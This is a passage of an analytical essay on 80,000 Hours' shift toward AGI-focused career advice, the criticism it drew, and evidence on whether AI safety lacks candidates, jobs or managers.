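80,000 Hours had been moving towards AI for some time, but upheaval in its leadership had made it hard to plan. After FTX collapsed, Howie Lempel left his post as chief executive of 80,000 Hours to run its parent charity, and interim arrangements lasted until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours says it didn't have enough stability to develop its strategy until then. In 2023 it had already restarted a service that sends employers lists of promising candidates, partly because there were more jobs to fill in AI safety, policy and security,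 and partly because its staff had come to think transformative AI was more likely to arrive soon. In mid-2024 it decided to launch a video programme.

In March 2025, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025) announced that the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. 80,000 Hours now thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It saw a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were settled, and thought it could help more people do so. It also said it didn't have enough writers and researchers to cover AI safety well along with everything else.

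This argument is about time and importance, and it doesn't depend on AI safety employers being short of applicants. Evidence of crowded hiring rounds therefore doesn't refute it, although such evidence does affect what an individual reader should do.

The shift affected articles most, because writing about other subjects would have taken time from writing about AI. Bowerman told readers not to expect new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. 80,000 Hours judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, so it could still cover subjects such as engineered pandemics. Over the following months, the web team published profiles of AI-enabled power grabs, catastrophic misuse of AI, and gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence little by little.

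The podcast team, which had covered various topics, began hiring to produce far more about AI. Advising changed less in substance, since advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. But they set a higher standard for applicants, which cut the number of calls by about 20%, and began approaching people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The job board kept listing jobs outside AI but became more selective about them. For global health, climate change and animal welfare, 80,000 Hours said it would rely more on outside evaluators and might overlook less established employers.

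80,000 Hours kept its old articles online, though less prominently, and went ahead with its plan to publish the general career guide as a book with Penguin Random House. In September 2026 the site still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems. Bowerman wrote that most of the very best careers now involved AGI, but that not everyone trying to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

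So far, the evidence on results is mostly about audiences. By mid-2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content as in all of 2024, mainly because of video. Its first long film, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views. 80,000 Hours cautions that its YouTube audience may be less engaged than its others, and views don't show whether people changed careers. Its service for employers had run 491 searches since 2023, and the organisation knew of 24 hires or other placements in which this help had made some difference. A later job advert, *Head of Legal/General Counsel*, says that 80,000 Hours has nearly doubled in size since mid-2025.

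### A shorter horizon, then a slightly longer one

The new timeline made the older advice on building skills harder to follow. In 2018, Todd had told people to think about what their field would need in 5 to 20 years. A student who began a five-year PhD in 2025 would finish in 2030, when, on the new view, AGI might already exist. Bowerman suggested readers consider work that would produce results sooner, whatever cause they worked on.

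80,000 Hours has since moved its expected date for AGI slightly later. After January 2026, it changed "AGI by 2030" to "AGI within the next decade" in its own site's version of the announcement, *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. A footnote explains that it still finds AGI by 2030 plausible but now thinks arrival between 2030 and 2035 is more likely. It gives neither period a probability above half, though the two combined could exceed half. For someone choosing between a quick move and several years of study, the later date makes it more likely that the slower preparation will be done in time to be useful.

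### Objections to the shift

The most popular criticism was that the movement was losing its main entry point. A forum member called Rockwell told Bowerman that the new plan seemed valuable, but that a service advising people in every cause had taken thirteen years to build and smaller projects couldn't replace it quickly. Rockwell wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a lean version of the old service and launch the AI work under another name. Rockwell added that if transformative AI was five years away, the world also needed experts on pandemics and nuclear weapons doing their best work, whether or not those experts accepted that forecast.

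Another critic, zdgroff, worked on AI full time and still thought central organisations shouldn't commit to one cause. The case for putting extinction risks first seems to depend on giving great weight to future generations, which many people reject. In a survey of the movement, about 30% of members said they wouldn't have got involved if it hadn't focused on their top cause.

The critics were right that a lot was at stake, since 59% of respondents to the 2024 survey of the movement named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else. Fenwick replied that staff had considered a separate website and might still create one, but they had to decide what to do with the people and the site they already had. He said the existing site didn't convey how urgent they thought AI was. He also pointed out that the career guide would stay and that AI had been the top-ranked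 problem for years. Jess Binksmith, another staff member, hoped an explicit focus would make the organisation's views clearer to readers.

That point about honesty is fair, because a site that presents many causes evenly while its staff think one matters far more can also mislead people. The worry remains that people who arrive through global health or animal welfare will find little new to read. Bowerman accepted that other areas would become more neglected and invited people to start new advice services for them.

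Some forum members were also uneasy that 80,000 Hours had made the decision without asking the wider movement. Fenwick said that one reason for publishing the strategy was to let others assess it and coordinate their own plans, and he invited feedback. But the organisation had committed to the strategy before inviting that feedback. Earlier warning would have given other groups time to fill the gaps. Another complaint was that 80,000 Hours had, in effect, declared the search for the best cause finished. Koehler answered that people and organisations trying to do good have always had to pick some intermediate goal.

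When asked about the criticism that 80,000 Hours keeps changing its recommendations, Todd replied that the best opportunities change as the world does, and that the organisation "wasn't fast enough" to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT. More than two years passed between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the announcement, and the turnover of chief executives explains only part of that delay. Whether the organisation was too slow depends largely on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI comes around 2030, those two years were a large share of the time available. If it takes decades, the delay did little harm, and losing a general careers service may do more.

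A longer-running dispute concerns the job board, which lists jobs at companies building advanced AI. Critics object that this helps those companies recruit and may speed up the technology that 80,000 Hours considers most dangerous. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some safety techniques also make AI systems more useful and so may hasten more capable ones. In its 2025 strategy, it gives working at an AI company as an example of a job in which people can do a lot of accidental harm, and says that they need to stay firmly focused on having a positive impact for the work to be good. This leaves much of the judgement to applicants, and the strategy has no rule for which company jobs the board should accept. A related difficulty led 80,000 Hours to split into a registered charity and a separate non-profit company in April 2025. It explained on the forum that advising someone who is considering a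 job at a for-profit falls outside what the UK regulator considers clearly charitable.

One critic, the forum member untanglerfish, also asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed to reach a particular benchmark by 2030. The announcement had promised only to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and set a "reasonably high threshold" for abandoning it. A single benchmark can be a poor measure of progress, but without a fixed trigger, outsiders can't easily tell whether 80,000 Hours is being patient or is reluctant to admit a mistake. When 80,000 Hours revised its timeline in 2026, it left the passage about these signs unchanged, still planning to identify them.

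## The dispute over whether there are enough jobs

80,000 Hours says AI safety needs many more people, but those who take its advice often compete with hundreds of others for one job. In a February 2026 forum post, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked how both could be true. Nick wrote that every new vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to attract a crowd of applicants with elite credentials, which didn't look "neglected" at the level of jobs. Nick also asked why employers didn't create more jobs if they had money and the problems were urgent.

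Critics argue that 80,000 Hours tells a very large audience that the field needs people, but the field is small and has few jobs, so most of those who respond can't get one, however capable they are. They may spend months finding this out, when an organisation that knew the odds could have told them at the start. This criticism can hold even if everything 80,000 Hours said was true. Nick suspected that a small elite would do the paid work while everybody else donated, volunteered or did research in their spare time. Nick thought this might be pragmatic, but that 80,000 Hours should then say it more plainly.

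*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* had made much the same complaint in July 2025. Its author had applied for about 25 roles since January, most of which had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, and one more than 1,200. Raw totals exaggerate the competition. A commenter told her that over 800 of the 1,200 applications were junk, because people now use websites that fill in applications automatically. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff gave lower figures for five of its hiring rounds, which drew between 91 and 137 applicants each, though even at that level nearly all applicants for a single post are rejected.

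### The job board manager's reply

Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, answered Nick the same day. He said that applicants with great credentials often lack the particular skills a role needs, or familiarity with AI safety or effective altruism, and that a need for more people doesn't mean organisations have the management capacity to take them on. He had drawn a similar distinction in the 2025 discussion, writing that the problems were short of talent even if the movement wasn't.

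Barnes largely conceded the critics' point about management capacity, since more applicants don't create more jobs. One forum member asked whether the field needed more jobs before it encouraged more people to apply. Nick asked why more money wasn't going into middle managers, onboarding and training, if a lack of these was holding everything back.

The point about context is a better answer, but Nick replied that an employer with 300 good applicants will choose whoever needs the least training, and everyone else will then seem to lack something. He argued that when technology companies were desperate for staff during the pandemic, they hired imperfect candidates and trained them. This comparison is a little unfair to small nonprofits, because a large employer can take more risks on each hire, as another commenter said of Google, which had almost 50,000 staff in 2013.

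Ebenezer Dukakis, another forum member, compared the situation to a vegan restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city, then runs out at the weekend after 50 customers. The others have driven across town for nothing, and hearing that the tacos really are delicious won't console them. Dukakis thought the restaurant could keep advertising but should mention that the tacos were for the first 50 customers.

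The comparison with a restaurant leaves out that employers can gain from extra applicants, since one of them may be better than the rest, while a restaurant gains nothing from customers it can't serve. This makes the problem harder to fix, because the time spent applying is the applicants' and employers have little reason to limit their number. Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several charities in the movement, doubted that anyone could explain the odds without putting off some of the people those charities need. That is a real drawback, though Todd had still given readers rough odds in 2018. One reader with small children in the family and a demanding job wrote that if employers could fill every post with recent graduates of elite colleges, it would be better to know.

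Barnes also pointed out that most impactful jobs aren't at effective altruist organisations, and the job board data supports him. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 540 employers placed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on the board. Only about 440 clearly came from nonprofits, compared with 645 from six AI companies and 386 from public institutions. Someone who applies only to well-known nonprofits therefore misses most of the openings. But this doesn't show that the other jobs are easier to get. When the 2025 applicant asked whether any paid job on the board attracted few applications, the 80,000 Hours staff member had no data, because only the employers have it.

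### What employers say they lack

In 2025 Barnes and Todd surveyed 38 people running AI safety organisations about hiring and reported the answers in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*. Employers had most trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. For jobs outside technical research, several respondents thought a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, a training organisation. Barnes found this encouraging. He told readers that they didn't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set, and that the job board had more than 300 AI safety roles.

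This is somewhat at odds with his later reply to Nick. If a short course can supply enough context, lacking it is a weak reason to reject hundreds of people who could take one. For some roles, employers probably want more than a short course can provide. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field had written about hiring, Zurek (2026) argues that even a junior fieldbuilder needs a broad network and knowledge that reading groups can't provide.

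80,000 Hours first sent the survey results to its newsletter, which has more than 500,000 subscribers. If 1% of them wanted one of the 300 roles, there would be about 17 people per role, not counting anyone who found the vacancies elsewhere. Barnes told subscribers how many roles there were, but not how many people usually applied.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* relayed advice from Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Kidd said the field was short of research managers, executives, founders, mid-career professionals and people happy to do support work. Research managers were scarce partly because people who cared about AI safety usually wanted to do the research themselves, although a good project manager or executive coach could do the job. An executive who had run a team of more than 30 might be very useful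 even with little experience of AI. Most of this advice is encouraging for experienced managers but of little help to recent graduates. The article also tells readers that they needn't be a perfect fit, especially when organisations are "bottlenecked on hiring", which suggests a shortage of applicants.

MATS's own interviews suggest otherwise. In late 2025, John Teichman spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He found many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring suffers, so employers look for candidates who can already work alone. They trust a respected colleague's recommendation more than credentials, interviews or even publications, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow,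 but internal headcount limits stopped them.

Teichman also found that AI was raising the standard for juniors. Junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers would notice, and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. These are impressions from interviews, few of which were about governance. But MATS exists to train researchers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of juniors. One reader asked where juniors should go to build up experience.

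### Fellows and vacancies

Zurek says many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but still expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, about twice the 1,100 staff counted at AI safety organisations in 2025. Policy and governance fellowships probably add several hundred more fellows. Ordinary vacancies can be just as competitive, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post.

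The job board had 3,654 postings over three years, or about 1,200 a year. At that rate, there would be roughly two new research fellows for every posting in 2026. Only 43% of the postings, or about 520 a year, listed research skills, so there would be four or five fellows for each of those.

The comparison is only suggestive, because postings have increased as the field has grown and the average is probably too low for 2026. One posting can also cover several hires, and many jobs never appear on the board. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, a guide for people new to AI safety, includes a guess that 30–50% of paid roles in the movement don't go through traditional open hiring rounds. If the board had listed every open round and nothing else, 1,200 postings a year would imply between 1,700 and 2,400 jobs, which would nearly close the gap. Some fellows also have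 a job or degree to go back to.

The odds are also worse for fellows because they compete with people who never did a fellowship and with staff moving between organisations, and because many of the jobs call for other skills. AI companies, for example, sought information-security skills in nearly half of their postings.

Data on what fellows do afterwards would be more useful. MATS reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and Zurek thinks fellows as a whole are quite unlikely to do much better than that. If 80% of the 2026 fellows stayed in the field, it would have to take in 1,600 to 2,000 of them in about a year. That would be extremely fast growth even if the field already employs a few thousand people, as 80,000 Hours believes, so a smaller share will probably stay.

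### Why posts stay open

Some jobs stay unfilled for months despite hundreds of applicants, partly because applicants lack the necessary skills. Zurek had heard that for many generalist jobs, almost no applicants met the employer's expectations. Some candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. In the 2025 forum discussion, a recruiter for animal charities reported that employers had readvertised 18% of the jobs she classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the rest. However, one AI safety employer routinely found at least 20 people in each hiring round who looked ready to advance.

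The shortage of managers explains why organisations create few junior posts and turn away people who need training. It is a weaker explanation for why vacancies stay open, unless they are for managers, because an organisation that advertises a post has presumably decided it can manage another person.

Employers are also very cautious, and some would rather leave a post empty than hire the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Whether such care is worthwhile depends on how much better the eventual hire is. In a 2024 survey of leaders in the movement, the median respondent valued their first choice over their second by $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. The 2025 applicant disregarded these figures, partly because she understood that only seven people had answered. Another commenter put the gap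 at about a third of the post's value but suspected that it was really much smaller, because running the same hiring process twice might well produce different winners.

Suppose an employer can immediately hire someone who would do two-thirds as much as the ideal candidate, but waits eight months for the ideal one. The better hire needs 16 months to make up for the lost work. If the first person would have done nine-tenths as much, catching up takes six years, and by then, on 80,000 Hours' timeline, AGI may have arrived. This calculation ignores the damage a really bad hire can do, which employers fear most, but it suggests that they should often settle for a good candidate sooner.

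Finally, employers favour people who know the community. Alex Parry, who had talked to many mid-career professionals trying to get in, wrote that a couple of years in effective altruist jobs could count for more than much more senior experience elsewhere. Some employers screen candidates by asking which events and programmes they have taken part in. This can make sense, because an experienced outsider may not share the organisation's aims, and Zurek notes that the available candidates are mostly committed juniors or seniors who lack that commitment. But it also keeps out the experienced managers whom people in the field say they need. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. A reader found this astounding, given that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has chapters in every state and about four million members.

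The shortage of experienced people who can supervise others is the best supported of these explanations, although much of the evidence comes from MATS and its co-director. Slow hiring and a preference for insiders make the shortage worse, and employers could change both without waiting for anyone to be trained.

### Whether money now outruns people

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that talent was the main limit on AI safety research. METR had 35 staff and wanted to be many times larger. It could raise the money it needed but struggled to hire, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. This closely matches Todd's original talent gap, but it is the experience of one employer with demanding technical standards,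 and so is weak evidence about a typical applicant's prospects.

Funders expect much more money. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), predicted in September that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic has since gone public. AI safety would get only part of that money.

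Grantmakers are also scarce. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people in the world make grants for AI safety work. One of them, Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving, said that when the foundation isn't funding something people want it to fund, the reason is often that its staff haven't had time to think about it. Through *Project Tailwind*, the foundation also began looking in 2026 for founders to take on "unsolved problems that no one owns". New organisations would create jobs, but they first need people able to start and run them.

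Money is still short in some places. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups that campaign on AI have had far less funding than the rest of the field and could put more to use within weeks. Gates founded one such group, so this isn't a neutral assessment. The new money also may not last. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the main funders depend heavily on the value of AI companies, and asks what would happen if that value fell by 80%.

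### What people can do without changing jobs

Conor Barnes still recommends earning to give for people who can't get one of these jobs. Grassroots groups want volunteers as well as money, and may take people whom employers turn down.

80,000 Hours has also begun suggesting actions that don't require an employer. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, from November 2026, Wiblin (2026) acknowledged that most people can't switch to working on AI full time, and proposed seven projects for the general public. He starts with sharing concerns with friends, family and colleagues, speaking up on social media, and contacting elected representatives. He argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that politicians feel little pressure because it isn't yet one of the public's top priorities. He thinks the public could collectively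 have more influence than the AI companies.

A campaign like this has no fixed number of places, so extra people don't crowd each other out as they do in a hiring round. Wiblin admits that each person's effect is modest, and it would be very hard to measure. He adds that talking to people about AI might lead one of them to take a full-time job in the field.
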